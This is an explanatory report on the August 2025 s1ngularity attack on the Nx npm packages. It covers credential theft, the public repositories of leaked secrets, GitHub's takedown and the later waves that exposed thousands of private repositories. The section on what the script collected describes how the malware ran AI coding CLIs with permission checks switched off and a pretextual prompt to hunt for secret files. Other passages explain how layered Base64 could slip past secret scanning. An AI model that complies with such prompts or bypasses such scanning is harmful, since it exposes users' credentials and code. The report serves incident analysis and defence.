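# The s1ngularity-repository leaks: how secrets stolen in the Nx attack were published on GitHub and private repositories were exposed

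## How stolen secrets were encoded and published from victims' own accounts, 26–27 August 2025

In the s1ngularity attack of late August 2025, an attacker stole credentials from software developers by publishing malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript and TypeScript projects. A script in these versions searched each machine that installed one and posted what it found in a new public GitHub repository under the victim's own account. GitHub took those repositories down within hours, but most of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked, and a day later attackers used them to make thousands of private repositories public.

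Nx helps teams build and test large codebases. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Target Popular Nx Build System in First AI-Weaponized Supply Chain Attack* reported that it was downloaded over four million times a week. Developers get it from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. An npm package can include an install script, which the npm client runs automatically after downloading the package, even if the developer never uses it. The script has the same access to files as the developer who started the installation.

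GitHub stores code in repositories. Anyone on the internet can read a public repository, but only accounts the owner has admitted can read a private one. A program that works on a user's behalf identifies itself to GitHub with a token, a string that works much like a password, so anyone with a copy can do what the token permits. A token's prefix shows its type. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* lists ghp_ for classic personal access tokens, gho_ for tokens issued to applications, and github_pat_ for "fine-grained" personal tokens. Tokens, API keys and private SSH keys are all secrets, which are credentials that give access to anyone who knows them.

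The attacker reached npm through a workflow, an automated job that GitHub ran for the Nx project. According to Nx's post-mortem, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the workflow copied the titles of proposed code changes into a shell command without checking them, so any commands in a title ran with write access to Nx's repository. The attacker used that access to start Nx's publishing workflow with an altered script, which sent out the project's npm publishing token.

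CIRCL's *MAL-2025-41440* (2025), a copy of Nx's security advisory in a Luxembourg vulnerability database, dates this to 24 August. The first malicious package appeared two days later, at 22:32:25 UTC on 26 August, according to SafeDep's *nx Build System Compromised Targeting Linux and MacOS developers* (2025). By 00:37 UTC there were eight malicious versions of the main package, and npm removed them all at 02:44, a little over four hours after the first appeared. Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, gives the window as five hours and twenty minutes, which fits a count up to 03:52, when Nx cut off the compromised account. Malicious versions of two lesser packages, @nx/key and @nx/enterprise-cloud, stayed on npm until 10:20.

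Some victims had never installed Nx on purpose. Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor, checked for the newest version of Nx by installing it, so opening the editor that evening could run the script. The advisory that CIRCL reproduces also lists AI agents, other editor extensions and packages that depend on Nx as less obvious ways Nx could have been installed.

### What the script collected

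Kurmi printed the whole script, and Aikido's *Popular nx packages compromised on npm* includes a second copy, so its steps are well established. On Windows, the script exited immediately. On Linux and macOS, it copied the machine's name, some operating system details and all the environment variables. Environment variables are named values that a shell passes to every program it starts, and developers commonly store API keys and database passwords in them.

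Next the script looked for the Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q command-line tools, which let a language model read files and run commands on the developer's machine. It ran any it found with permission checks switched off and a prompt to search the disk for certain kinds of files and list their paths in a text file. It also saved up to 200,000 characters of each tool's output, including any refusals. The security company Deepwatch examined five uploaded samples and found a refusal from Gemini in one. The tools refused or failed more than half the time.

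The script got the GitHub token from the GitHub CLI, GitHub's command-line program. When a developer logs in through the program, it stores a token on the machine, which one of its commands can print. The script ran that command and kept the output if it began with gho_ or ghp_. It then looked up the username logged in to npm and, if there was one, copied the configuration file where npm stores its tokens.

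The script then added a line to the shell's startup files that tried to shut the computer down whenever the developer opened a new terminal. Next, it read each file on the list the AI tools had written and added the contents, but not the paths, to the data it was collecting. Anyone who decodes an upload therefore has to identify the files from their contents or from the tool's printed output.

The script put all this into one JSON document, which is plain text organized into named fields. It then used the stolen token to create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account, waited a second and a half, and uploaded the encoded document as a single file called results.b64.

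### Infected machines that left no repository

Without a usable GitHub token, the script skipped creating the repository and uploading the data, but by then it had done everything else. A developer who had never installed the GitHub CLI could therefore have an infected machine but no leaked data in their GitHub account. The same was true of a developer who had logged in to the CLI with a fine-grained token, because the script did not accept the prefix github_pat_. For the token types it did accept, GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository contents* requires the "repo" scope to upload a file. If GitHub rejected the request to create the repository or the request to upload the file, the script ended without any message.

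*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a follow-up study by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes a broader group of Nx users, of unknown size, who may have run the malware and had secrets gathered and saved to disk but not uploaded. The script that Kurmi printed, however, holds the secrets only in memory, so they are lost when the program ends. It writes only the list of file paths and the shutdown lines to disk. It also has no fallback address, so it could not upload the collected data from a machine without a usable token.

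This makes the repositories a poor measure of how many machines ran the malware, but a good measure of how many people had secrets published. A missing repository proved little to an individual developer, since GitHub might already have removed it. The advisory therefore pointed users to their account's security log, which records when repositories are created. The shutdown lines were the most reliable trace on the machine, because the script tried to write them whether or not it had found a token or an AI tool.

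### Three repository names, at least three payloads

Wiz's initial report, *s1ngularity*, listed three names for the new repositories: s1ngularity-repository, s1ngularity-repository-0 and s1ngularity-repository-1. In its follow-up, Wiz traced the names to three payloads in different versions of the main package. The payloads also contained different instructions for what the AI tools should find. The times below are from the advisory, converted to UTC.

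| Repository name | Versions of nx, with time of publication | What the AI tools had to look for |
|---|---|---|
| s1ngularity-repository | 21.5.0 (22:32), 20.9.0 (22:39), 20.11.0 (00:16) | Cryptocurrency wallets, key files, files of environment settings |
| s1ngularity-repository-0 | 21.6.0 (23:54), 21.7.0 (00:17) | Text files of many kinds, on the pretext of an authorised security test |
| s1ngularity-repository-1 | 21.8.0 and 20.12.0 (both 00:37) | Configuration and environment files, leaving out source code |

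Version 20.10.0 is missing from Wiz's list. Its release in the same minute as 21.6.0 is only weak evidence that it used -0, because Wiz assigns 20.11.0 and 21.7.0, published a minute apart, to different payloads. The advisory's appendix also contains a request to the AI tools that matches none of the three Wiz printed. It may belong to 20.10.0 or to one of the supporting packages. Either way, there seem to have been at least four variants, which is compatible with Wiz's count of "at least three".

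Wiz found that some people ran the malware more than once and ended up with several repositories, so the number of repositories does not exactly match the number of victims.

### Double or triple Base64

The attacker's results.b64 file had two layers of Base64 encoding at one stage and three at another, so published accounts of it differ. GitGuardian, a company that monitors public GitHub for leaked secrets, describes double encoding in *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025), while Kurmi describes triple encoding.

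Base64 is a way of writing any data in 64 printable characters. It takes the data three bytes at a time, cuts those 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes one character for each group. If fewer than three bytes remain at the end, equals signs fill the gap. Base64 uses no key, so anyone can reverse it.

A classic personal access token starts with the four characters `ghp_`. Encoding them once gives `Z2hwXw==`, which has eight characters, and encoding that result gives `WjJod1h3PT0=`, which has twelve. Padding exaggerates the growth in such a short string. In longer data, each layer adds about a third, so 300 bytes become 400 characters, then 536, then 716.

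The script encodes its JSON document three times before sending it, but the recovery instructions from Kurmi and GitGuardian each decode the stored file only twice. GitHub's upload interface probably removes the other layer. GitHub's documentation requires a new file's content to be sent in Base64, and the sample value there decodes once to "my new file contents", which is evidently the text the user wants to store. This suggests that GitHub decodes the content once before storing it, which would explain why a document encoded three times needs decoding only twice.

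The script encoded each file found through the AI tools separately before adding it to the JSON document, because JSON holds only text and a wallet file may contain bytes that are not text. Someone reading results.b64 therefore has to decode twice to reach the tokens and environment variables, and a third time to read a collected file.

### What the encoding could hide from GitHub's scanners

GitGuardian takes the encoding as a sign that the attacker wanted to evade "basic detection mechanisms", though no statement from the attacker confirms this. The interpretation is reasonable, because the upload interface required only one layer of encoding, and a JSON document is already text and didn't need the other two. But a programmer who misunderstood the interface, or who only wanted to make the contents look obscure, could have produced the same file.

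Whatever the intention, encoding interferes with automated scanning. GitHub scans public repositories for secrets automatically and for free. According to GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns*, it detects secrets tied to a particular service using regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, such as a known prefix followed by a certain number of letters and digits. Base64 encoding destroys these patterns by changing the text, so that the prefix `ghp_`, for example, becomes `Z2hwXw==`.

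A scanner can search for the encoded prefix instead. Truffle Security's *Secret scanning encoded and archived data* gives the example of Amazon's cloud keys, which begin with AKIA, or QUtJQ once encoded; a search of GitHub for the encoded string returned over 4,000 results. But Base64 works in groups of three bytes, so the encoded form of a prefix depends on where in a group it begins. With a double quotation mark in front, as in JSON, `ghp_` encodes to `ImdocF8=`, which doesn't contain the earlier string. Decoding anything that looks like Base64 and searching the result is more reliable, though a scanner has to decode twice if the data was encoded twice.

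GitHub (2025) had announced in February that its scanner now detected Base64-encoded GitHub tokens, including personal access tokens and OAuth tokens, the two types this script stole. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning detects Base64-encoded secrets and more* (2025), coverage was extended to encoded secrets from other companies in October 2025, two months after the attack. These included keys for Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and for Anthropic's models. So if results.b64 had been encoded only once, the coverage announced by the time of the attack would have included a stolen GitHub token but not a stolen Amazon key.

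When GitHub detects a valid OAuth token or personal access token in a public repository, it automatically revokes the token, according to its documentation. GitHub (2015) introduced this practice for OAuth tokens. The safeguard would have made the tokens uploaded in results.b64 useless soon after publication, but it did not work, and Wiz found most of them still valid on the morning of 28 August.

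The double encoding would explain the failure if GitHub's scanner decodes only one layer, but it is unclear whether it does. GitHub's list of patterns does not give a number of layers, and *Secret scanning detection scope*, which covers limits such as oversized pushes and outdated token formats, does not mention nested encoding. The upload route could also explain the failure. The 2015 announcement concerned tokens sent with the git push command, while the malware created its file through GitHub's programming interface, and GitHub's description of revocation does not specify whether both routes count as a push. The tokens' survival is evidence that automatic revocation missed this file, but it does not show which explanation is correct.

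The encoding did not protect the secrets from human readers. Deepwatch called the repositories trivial to find through GitHub's own search because the repository and file names were predictable, and the .b64 extension identified the encoding to anyone who did not recognise it.

### Why the attacker used the victims' accounts

Data thieves usually need somewhere to send what they steal, but running their own server costs money and leaves records that investigators can follow. The attacker published from the victims' accounts instead, which required no infrastructure. Wiz believes the attacker did this to limit their own exposure.

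The theft of Nx's npm token had followed the same principle on a smaller scale. According to Wiz, the attacker appears to have used webhook.site, a service that gives out web addresses and records whatever is sent to them. It limits anonymous users to 100 records, which is enough for one npm token but far too few for secrets stolen through a package with millions of weekly downloads. The attacker behind the Shai-Hulud malware hit this limit in a later npm attack, in September 2025. According to ramimac.me's *Shai-Hulud* (2025), webhook.site accepted 100 requests carrying stolen data and then quickly deactivated the address.

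GitHub had no such ceiling for this purpose, because each victim's account held only that victim's data. The attacker could download every results.b64 without an account or token, because GitHub's interface for reading files requires no login for public repositories. The upload traffic may also have looked harmless, since developers' machines routinely communicate with GitHub. But when Kurmi ran one of the malicious versions under StepSecurity's monitoring tool, the tool flagged the calls to GitHub as anomalous, because a package installation ordinarily makes none.

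This arrangement meant that the attacker could not keep the stolen data private. While the repositories were public, anyone who knew their name could copy the data, and Wiz gathered the data of more than a thousand victims.

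## What the first wave exposed and how GitHub took it down, 27 August 2025

GitGuardian could also read the stolen data after GitHub had removed it from view, because the company records public activity on GitHub as it happens and keeps the files. GitGuardian (2025) used this archive to count the repositories with "s1ngularity-repository" in their names and the secrets inside them, and then tested which secrets still worked.

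Wiz collected the contents of over a thousand uploads, but its main figure was the number of users affected. The code-scanning company Semgrep gave another early estimate in its *Security Alert* (2025), writing on 27 August that at least 1,400 people had one of the repositories in their account. Semgrep did not explain how it got this number.

| | GitGuardian | Wiz |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories with the name | 1,346 | "thousands" |
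| Repositories with at least one secret | 1,079 | no figure |
| Users with leaked secrets | no figure | over 1,700 |
| Distinct secrets | 2,349 | over 2,000 ("verified") |
| Secrets that still worked | over 1,100 | over 1,000 GitHub tokens, dozens of cloud and npm credentials |
| Files collected through AI tools | no figure | over 20,000, from 225 users |

Wiz counted 1,700 users and GitGuardian counted 1,346 repositories, but there should be more repositories than users because some users had several. Either GitGuardian missed some repositories or Wiz counted too many users. Timing probably explains much of the gap. GitGuardian counted on 27 August, while new repositories were still appearing, and the summary at the top of its article gives a higher figure, over 1,400. Wiz published its total several days later.

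Wiz's total is also partly inferred. Wiz had the contents of only some of the uploads, and reasoned that every user with a repository had leaked at least a GitHub token, because the script needed one to create the repository. But the script created the repository before it sent the file, so if the upload then failed, the victim had an empty repository and had leaked nothing.

GitGuardian found no secrets in 267 of the repositories it examined, about a fifth. Failed uploads may be one reason, and pranks may be another. GitGuardian decoded one file and found a link to the video for Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up", an old internet joke. It attributed the link to an attacker, but the script that Kurmi published contains no such link, so a bystander may have copied the repository name for fun.

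Wiz did not define "verified", but it probably meant that the 2,000 secrets were genuine, without claiming that all of them still worked. Researchers who look for leaked secrets often use the word for secrets they have tested successfully, which would mean that Wiz found nearly twice as many working secrets as GitGuardian. However, the working credentials listed in Wiz's first report add up to roughly GitGuardian's 1,100. Wiz also wrote that other reports had reached similar totals, and GitGuardian's similar total includes secrets that no longer worked.

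Mixing GitGuardian's and Wiz's figures gives misleading averages. SecurityWeek's *Over 6,700 Private Repositories Made Public in Nx Supply Chain Attack* put "more than 2,300 secrets" and Wiz's 1,700 users in the same sentence, and dividing one by the other gives about 1.4 secrets per user. In GitGuardian's data alone, the average is 2.2 secrets for each repository that contained any. Even that understates what each victim lost, because a company key found on several machines is counted only once.

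### The kinds of secret

The most common secrets in GitGuardian's data were credentials for GitHub, npm, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI. This fits what the script collected. Wiz later reported that almost 100 of the leaked npm tokens, over 40% of the total, still worked, which implies that just under 250 leaked. GitGuardian also found credentials for Artifactory, a server where companies store the packages their software uses, and warned that anyone holding them could attack large companies.

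Most of the secrets seem to have come from developers' own computers. GitGuardian found that 85% of the infected systems ran macOS, though the script skipped Windows, so the figure covers only Mac and Linux machines. Wiz also saw uploads from automated build systems such as GitHub Actions, which often hold credentials for publishing or deploying software.

The largest group of working secrets was what GitGuardian called "GitHub OAuth App Keys". GitGuardian found this surprising and attributed it to the application that connects GitHub to Nx Cloud, a hosted service from the company behind Nx. That explanation does not fit the script very well. The script took its token from the GitHub CLI and created no repository without one, so every genuine upload contained a CLI token. When a developer logs in to the CLI through a browser, GitHub issues an OAuth token with the prefix gho_. These tokens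 alone could easily have formed the largest group. Some victims also had no projects that used Nx, and so had no obvious reason to connect Nx Cloud.

GitGuardian's label may have added to the confusion. Its documentation page *GitHub OAuth App Keys* uses the term for credentials that belong to an application itself. Tokens that let an application act for a user, like the one stored by the CLI, have a separate entry, *GitHub OAuth Token*. GitGuardian may have used the wrong name in its article. If it did use the detector for application keys, which raises an alert only for secrets that work, a repository whose owner had already revoked the token could have appeared to contain no secret.

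Nx's advice fits the CLI explanation. Strumpflohner wrote in Nx's post-mortem that the attack never affected Nx Cloud, and told victims to revoke the GitHub CLI's access. The advisory, reproduced by CIRCL, links to the settings page for doing so. Disconnecting Nx Cloud instead would have left the stolen token working. Revoking the CLI's access cancelled its gho_ token, but some developers had logged in with a manually created ghp_ token, which they had to delete separately.

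The uploads also show that the AI tools' file search added little. GitGuardian identified 366 systems on which the script had targeted an AI tool, and the tool wrote the list of files on only 95 of them (26%). Wiz found that the search led to stolen files in under a quarter of cases. That figure seems to cover all victims, including the half who had no such tool, since Wiz counted 250 successful cases in a sample of over a thousand. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time, and Gemini's default restriction to its working folder stopped almost a quarter of its attempts. Often a tool searched only Nx's own folder, so the script uploaded 14 or 15 harmless files. Wiz found fewer than 100 unique valid secrets in the 20,000 files, mostly for AI services and cloud platforms, and saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency data. If GitGuardian's total of 1,100 working secrets is about right, the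 AI search supplied less than a tenth of them.

### The takedown

Nx published its security advisory at 05:53 UTC on 27 August. According to the advisory's timeline, GitHub began making the repositories private at 09:05, about ten and a half hours after the first malicious version appeared on npm. Wiz's first report gives the time as 09:00 and the length of the exposure as around eight hours.

Both durations can be right. A repository could have been public for at most ten and a half hours before the takedown began, and one created at 01:00 would have been public for eight. Wiz did not give a starting point, but eight hours before the takedown is shortly after the attacker released the last malicious versions, at 00:37.

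Accounts differ on what GitHub did to the repositories. In a single advisory, Nx wrote that GitHub had made them private, that it might have deleted them, and that it had started to "deactivate or archive" them. Wiz wrote that GitHub had disabled them, and GitGuardian that it had deleted them. The difference matters to victims, who can still open a repository that has been made private but not one that has been deleted. Archiving only makes a repository read-only, so it would not have ended the exposure. GitHub evidently kept at least some of the data, since Nx told victims whose repository had disappeared that GitHub support could provide the contents. GitHub may also have treated some repositories differently from others.

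GitHub appears never to have published its own account of the takedown, though it could settle the question. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), published that September, promised details of recent incidents on npm but described only the later Shai-Hulud attack. In *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, McCarty (2025) wrote that GitHub had advised organizations to look for repositories with names beginning "s1ngularity-repository-" and to treat any they found as a security incident. He gave no source, and the hyphen at the end better fits the names from the second wave.

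New repositories kept appearing after the takedown began. Wiz noticed a few, and GitGuardian could still open ten at "4:50pm CET" on 27 August. This was probably 14:50 UTC, since France was on summer time. GitGuardian wrote that the secrets it found had leaked between 00:32:48 and 15:36:57 that day, but did not name a time zone.

These times are probably in French local time too, though this is an inference from GitGuardian being a French company and from the timing of the first leak. In that case, the earliest leak came at 22:32:48 UTC on 26 August, within a minute of the first malicious version's release, which is fast but possible for an automated installation on a machine without AI tools. If the times were in UTC, the first leak would have come two hours after the release, even though the package has millions of weekly downloads, and two minutes after a user had reported the malware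 to Nx.

On the same reading, the latest leak came at 13:36:57 UTC, four and a half hours after GitHub began its takedown and more than three hours after npm had removed the last malicious packages. The malicious packages could still be installed because developers' machines and many companies' internal registries keep copies of downloaded packages. Nx told users to clear the copies from both.

### What remained exposed

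The takedown stopped new readers from finding the repositories, but it could not remove copies already made. GitGuardian called it "a safe bet" that the attacker had downloaded everything before the takedown, and thought that opportunists might have done so too. GitGuardian had no record of those downloads, but Wiz's collection shows that an outsider could gather the files in bulk.

Nor did the takedown disable any secrets. About half of those in GitGuardian's count still worked after most of the repositories had gone.

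Outsiders who found the data could cancel only some of these tokens. GitHub's *Credential revocation API to revoke exposed PATs is now generally available* (2025) had announced a service in April that let anyone report a leaked personal access token, without logging in or owning the token. GitHub revoked reported tokens that were valid and emailed their owners. The service accepted up to 1,000 tokens per request, so a researcher could have reported every ghp_ token from this attack within minutes. Neither Wiz nor GitGuardian mentioned doing so.

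The service did not yet accept OAuth tokens, which were probably the majority here. GitHub added support for them on 26 March 2026, seven months after the attack (GitHub, 2026). GitHub (2026) explained that summer that recent attacks had placed stolen credentials in publicly accessible content, but it did not name Nx. GitHub did not need the service to revoke its own tokens, but it cancelled most of the stolen ones in bulk only after the second wave.

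The takedown also hid evidence from the victims. Semgrep warned that searching GitHub for the repository name was "not enough". An account's security log could show that the repository had existed, but not what was in it. A victim who wanted to know the contents had to ask GitHub support for the file, then email Nx for decoding instructions.

GitGuardian offered a quicker check by adding hashes of the secrets it had found to HasMySecretLeaked, its public lookup service. A hash is a fingerprint calculated from the secret, and the service compares hashes so that users never have to send the secret itself. A match meant that the secret had leaked, but a secret with no match could still have leaked, because Wiz's larger total suggests that GitGuardian had missed some repositories.

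### Who received a warning

Nx began contacting affected users and its own clients at 06:32 UTC, two and a half hours before the takedown. It also searched GitHub for leaked repositories and opened an issue in those it found. An issue is a message attached to a repository, and GitHub normally notifies the owner when someone posts one. Outsiders can't post issues in a private repository, so the takedown would have prevented Nx from reaching the remaining victims this way.

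These warnings, including Nx's message, went to individual developers and often did not reach their employers. Many programmers use one GitHub account for both personal and work projects. The script always created the repository under the user's account, even when the stolen token also gave access to company code. A company's audit log covers activity in its own repositories, so the new repository usually did not appear there.

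Wiz used the leaked data to identify the victims' employers and contacted over 50 major organizations directly. The vast majority told Wiz they had not previously known that the attack affected them.

McCarty, head of research at the security company Safety, spoke to several victims who had noticed changes to their shell startup files or other local files, and wrote that none of them had disabled their GitHub or npm keys. He did not say how many people he had asked, but this is consistent with the large number of tokens that still worked when the second wave began on 28 August.

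## How stolen tokens were used to make private repositories public, 28–31 August 2025

The second wave depended on stolen tokens that still worked. Wiz tested the leaked GitHub tokens and found that almost 90% were valid on the morning of 28 August, about a day after GitHub had taken down the first wave's repositories, and almost 80% were valid on the evening of the 29th. By the evening of the 30th, GitHub had revoked the stolen tokens in bulk, which left roughly 5% working.

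The second wave ended in the early hours of 29 August, before the mass revocation could have stopped it. Most of the tokens still worked that evening, so the attacker did not stop for lack of them. The script may have reached the end of its list, or GitHub may have blocked it in some other way.

The slow decline before the mass revocation presumably came from victims who cancelled their own tokens. If Wiz's rates held for all 1,700 affected users, a fall of ten percentage points means about 170 of them did so in a day and a half. GitHub appears to have given no reason for waiting. Revoking a token also breaks any legitimate tool that uses it, which is a reason for caution, but by the evening of 28 August anyone searching GitHub could see the harm caused by leaving the tokens active.

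### What a stolen token could do

GitHub's programming interface lets a program change a repository's settings with a single request that identifies the repository, carries a token and gives the new values. GitHub's reference for the self-hosted edition of its software lists both name and visibility among the settings, so one request can rename a private repository and make it public. Because the files and their history stay where they are, the attacker didn't need to download or upload any code to publish it.

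A stolen token can be used to make a private repository public only if its scopes allow it. Scopes limit what a program can do on a user's behalf. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the "repo" scope gives full access to public and private repositories. GitHub CLI tokens normally have this scope. The manual page for the login command, *gh auth login*, lists it as a minimum requirement, and *gh auth refresh* adds that users cannot remove it. Even a developer who used the CLI only for public projects therefore had a token that could reach private ones. The CLI also requires a scope for reading organization membership, which would have helped an attacker identify the victim's organizations.

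A token can never do more than its user can, whatever its scopes, so the user's role in each repository also matters. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* describes five roles, from Read to Admin, and only Admin can change a repository's visibility. Organization owners have admin access to all of the organization's repositories, so a single owner's token could expose all of its code. This may be how one organization in Wiz's data had over 700 repositories published.

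The attacker could read more repositories than they published, because every role, including Read, allows a user to download the code. Someone with the token of a developer who had the Write role in 200 repositories could have copied them all, but could not have made any of them public. Wiz advised organizations to check their logs for a single user copying many repositories in a short time, but did not say how many cases it had seen.

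### Settings that could block publication

An organization can allow only its owners to change a repository's visibility. According to GitHub's *Restricting repository visibility changes in your organization*, an owner does this by switching off the option that lets members change visibility. GitHub then rejects such a request from anyone who isn't an owner, even a repository administrator. By default, any member with admin access to a repository can change its visibility, according to GitHub's older page *Repository permission levels for an organization*.

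Organizations can also forbid members to create public repositories, but that setting gave no protection. GitHub warns that people with admin access can still make an existing private repository public. The Open Source Security Foundation's guidance, *non_admins_can_create_public_repositories*, tells organizations to check for this gap. Even a setting that blocks members from making private repositories public would not have stopped a thief with an owner's token, or prevented someone with a less privileged token from downloading code.

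### Forks that outlast the repair

Making a repository private again did not always end the exposure. Citing accounts from the community, Kurmi reported that attackers were also forking organizations' repositories into the compromised users' own accounts. A fork is a copy that GitHub keeps linked to the original. Kurmi did not say how many forks were made.

If an attacker forks a repository while it is public, the fork is also public and stays public if the original becomes private, according to GitHub's *Forks*. A company could therefore make its repository private within minutes and still have a public copy in an employee's personal account, where its administrators might not think to look. The detection rule *GitHub Private Repository Turned Public*, on Detection.FYI, describes forking as a common way for attackers to keep access after the owner makes the repository private again.

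When a private repository is made public, its existing private forks stay private but are detached from it. Normally, when a company removes someone's access to a private repository, GitHub deletes that person's private forks of it. GitHub may not delete a detached fork, which would leave a copy of the code in an account that the attacker can still access.

GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility* explains that when a private repository becomes public, so do any changes that developers had previously saved to its private forks. One developer's stolen token could therefore also expose a colleague's unfinished work that was not in the original repository.

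Kurmi advised organizations to make the repositories private, disconnect the affected users, revoke all their tokens and SSH keys, and then delete any forks. If an organization made a repository private without revoking the token, the attacker could have made it public again.

### Ten hours of publication

The second wave lasted from roughly 16:00 UTC on 28 August to 02:00 UTC on the 29th, according to Wiz's first report, which the company updated during the attack. Kurmi's timeline dates it to 20:00 on the 28th, but that was when Brian Kohan and the security researcher Adnan Khan alerted the community. Wiz had already recorded the wave in an update marked 18:00.

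| Wiz's count | Users and organizations | Repositories made public |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August, 18:00 UTC | over 190 | over 3,000 |
| 29 August, 14:00 UTC | over 400 | over 5,500 |
| Follow-up study | at least 480 | over 6,700 |

If the attacker published 5,500 repositories in ten hours, the average was about nine a minute, but the pace was probably uneven. By Wiz's times, the first 3,000 took two hours (25 a minute) and the next 2,500 took eight (about five a minute). The real difference may be smaller, because the start time is approximate and Wiz may have added the first count some time after 18:00.

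Wiz attributed the publication to a single-threaded Python script, which handles tasks one at a time. This fits the pace, since even 25 repositories a minute leaves more than two seconds for each. The attacker connected through Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address, so the addresses in GitHub's records would not lead directly to a person.

The script identified itself to GitHub as versions 2.32.3 and 2.32.4 of python-requests, a common Python library. The malicious Nx packages had identified themselves as axios, a JavaScript library. The change of tools is weak evidence about whether the same person carried out both waves. Anyone who had copied the first wave's uploads could have run the second.

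Companies had a better chance of seeing the second wave than the first in their own audit logs, because the second wave altered repositories they owned. Wiz told organizations to search their logs for "s1ngularity" in the repository field of repo.access events. They could also look for GitHub's later mass revocation, which appears as org_credential_authorization.deauthorize with "github-staff" as the actor.

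GitGuardian tracked the second wave through GitHub's public activity feed, which records a PublicEvent when a repository becomes public. It inferred from the repository ID numbers that the attacker had renamed the repositories before making them public. GitGuardian did not explain this inference in detail, but the entries probably already showed the new names. A single request that changed both the name and the visibility could have produced the same entries, so the feed may not prove that these were separate steps.

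Because the repositories shared a name, anyone could find the exposed code with a single search, and GitHub could easily identify them. Wiz wrote that GitHub eventually removed them, but Wiz did not say when or how. This takedown needed more care than the first, because the repositories held the victims' own work, and companies could have lost their code if GitHub had deleted them outright.

### The third wave

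On the evening of 31 August, two compromised users began publishing more than 500 repositories that belonged to one organization. Wiz, which did not name the organization, reported that the repository names ended in "_bak" and that each description was "S1ngularity". Searching repository names for "s1ngularity", which had worked for the first two waves, would therefore have missed these.

This happened at least a day after GitHub's mass revocation. The attacker may have used tokens from the 5% that still worked, or other credentials found in the stolen data. Wiz did not say which. It wrote that the two users had "uploaded" the repositories. That wording and the "_bak" ending suggest that the attacker published copies made earlier instead of changing the originals. If so, revoking tokens could not have recovered the code, though it might have stopped the attacker from publishing it from those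 two accounts.

### Why the repository counts differ

GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories made public in the second wave, about 60% more than Wiz's 6,700. No known published source, including the two companies' own accounts, explains the difference. Timing may explain the differing counts for the first wave, but it cannot explain these, because Wiz published its lower figure after GitGuardian published the higher one.

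The most likely explanation is that the companies collected their data differently, but this is conjecture. GitGuardian's archive can include a repository that its owner made private again within a minute, while a search of GitHub finds only what is public at the time. Wiz did not describe its counting method, but it presented its figure as a minimum.

GitGuardian's count could also be too low or too high. In the conference presentation *The Forensic Trail On GitHub*, Wiz researchers McCarthy and Cohen (2025) warned that GitHub does not log every event publicly and that outside companies' collections have gaps, which would make a count too low. GitGuardian's count would be too high if it included forks or unrelated repositories. Wiz's figure is therefore the safer minimum, and GitGuardian's is a plausible estimate of the full number.

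Some press reports gave a total of about 2,180 affected accounts, which is the sum of Wiz's figures of 1,700 users in the first wave and 480 accounts in the second. This total may count some victims twice, because a first-wave victim whose own private repositories then became public could appear in both figures.

At most about 160 accounts could have been counted twice, because two thirds of the 480 accounts were organizations and Wiz's first figure covered only users. If all of them were, the total would fall to about 2,020. Both totals combine users and organizations, and neither is the number of stolen tokens that the attacker used in the second wave. One employee's token could give access to several organizations, and several employees' tokens could give access to the same one.

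### Whole codebases and their secrets

After publishing what the malware had found on developers' machines, the attackers published entire projects in a second wave. These included earlier versions of the code, which can still contain passwords that developers have deleted from the current version. According to GitGuardian's figures, the second wave exposed more secrets than the first.

| GitGuardian's count | First wave | Second wave |
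|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 1,346 | 10,767 |
| Repositories with at least one secret | 1,079 (80%) | 2,399 (22%) |
| Secrets | 2,349 | 82,901 |
| Secrets that still worked | over 1,100 (about half) | 11,168 (13%) |

The second wave exposed about ten times as many working secrets as the first. The total number of secrets rose about 35-fold, but that comparison is less reliable. GitGuardian described the first wave's secrets as distinct but did not say this of the second's, so the same password in several repositories may be counted more than once. A smaller share of the second wave's secrets worked, which is unsurprising because old code often contains expired keys. Some secrets not counted as working may also have worked, because an outsider usually can't test a password for a database inside a company's network.

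GitGuardian called the proportion of repositories with secrets "far beyond what we usually see". GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) found a secret in at least 4.61% of the public repositories it scanned in 2024, about a fifth of the rate in the second wave. A later GitGuardian study, reported by SecurityBrief Asia, found that internal repositories were about six times as likely as public ones to contain hardcoded secrets. The high rate in the second wave is therefore probably normal for private repositories, where developers don't expect outsiders to read their code.

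The owners of this code may never have installed Nx. A stolen token gave access to every repository its user could reach, whether or not that repository used Nx. An organization that avoided Nx could still have its code exposed because an employee or contractor with admin access had opened an editor with the Nx Console extension while working on something else. Checking the organization's own projects for the malicious versions would not have revealed this risk.

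The damage was also harder to repair, because a company could replace an exposed key once it knew about it but could not withdraw source code that someone had already downloaded. To find the keys, the company had to search every exposed repository and its history. GitGuardian sent 482 emails to developers whose secrets it had found, and Wiz identified thousands of working credentials in the same repositories.

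## What the leaked credentials led to after August 2025

Some of the leaked credentials gave access to companies' own systems as well as to code on GitHub. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026*, published in March 2026, gives the fullest account of an attacker using them to break into a company's systems. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated the break-in for the victim, which Google did not name.

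### One company's break-in

An employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension, which triggered an update and ran the malware. The malware stole the employee's GitHub token and posted it in a public repository named s1ngularity-repository-1. Later that day, someone used the token to enter the company's GitHub environment.

Two days after the infection, a group that Google calls UNC6426 began searching that environment with a tool that extracts secrets from automated build jobs. (Google uses "UNC", short for "uncategorized", for activity it has not matched to a known group.) The group found credentials for a service account, which is an account used by programs rather than people.

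With the service account, the group could get into the company's Amazon cloud. Many companies let build jobs on GitHub deploy software to the cloud. Under a standard called OpenID Connect, GitHub confirms the job's identity, and Amazon gives the job temporary credentials for a role with set permissions. The company then has no permanent Amazon key to leak, but an intruder who can start a build job can get the same temporary credentials. This company's deployment role could also create new roles, and UNC6426 used it to create one with full administrator rights less than 72 hours after the infection.

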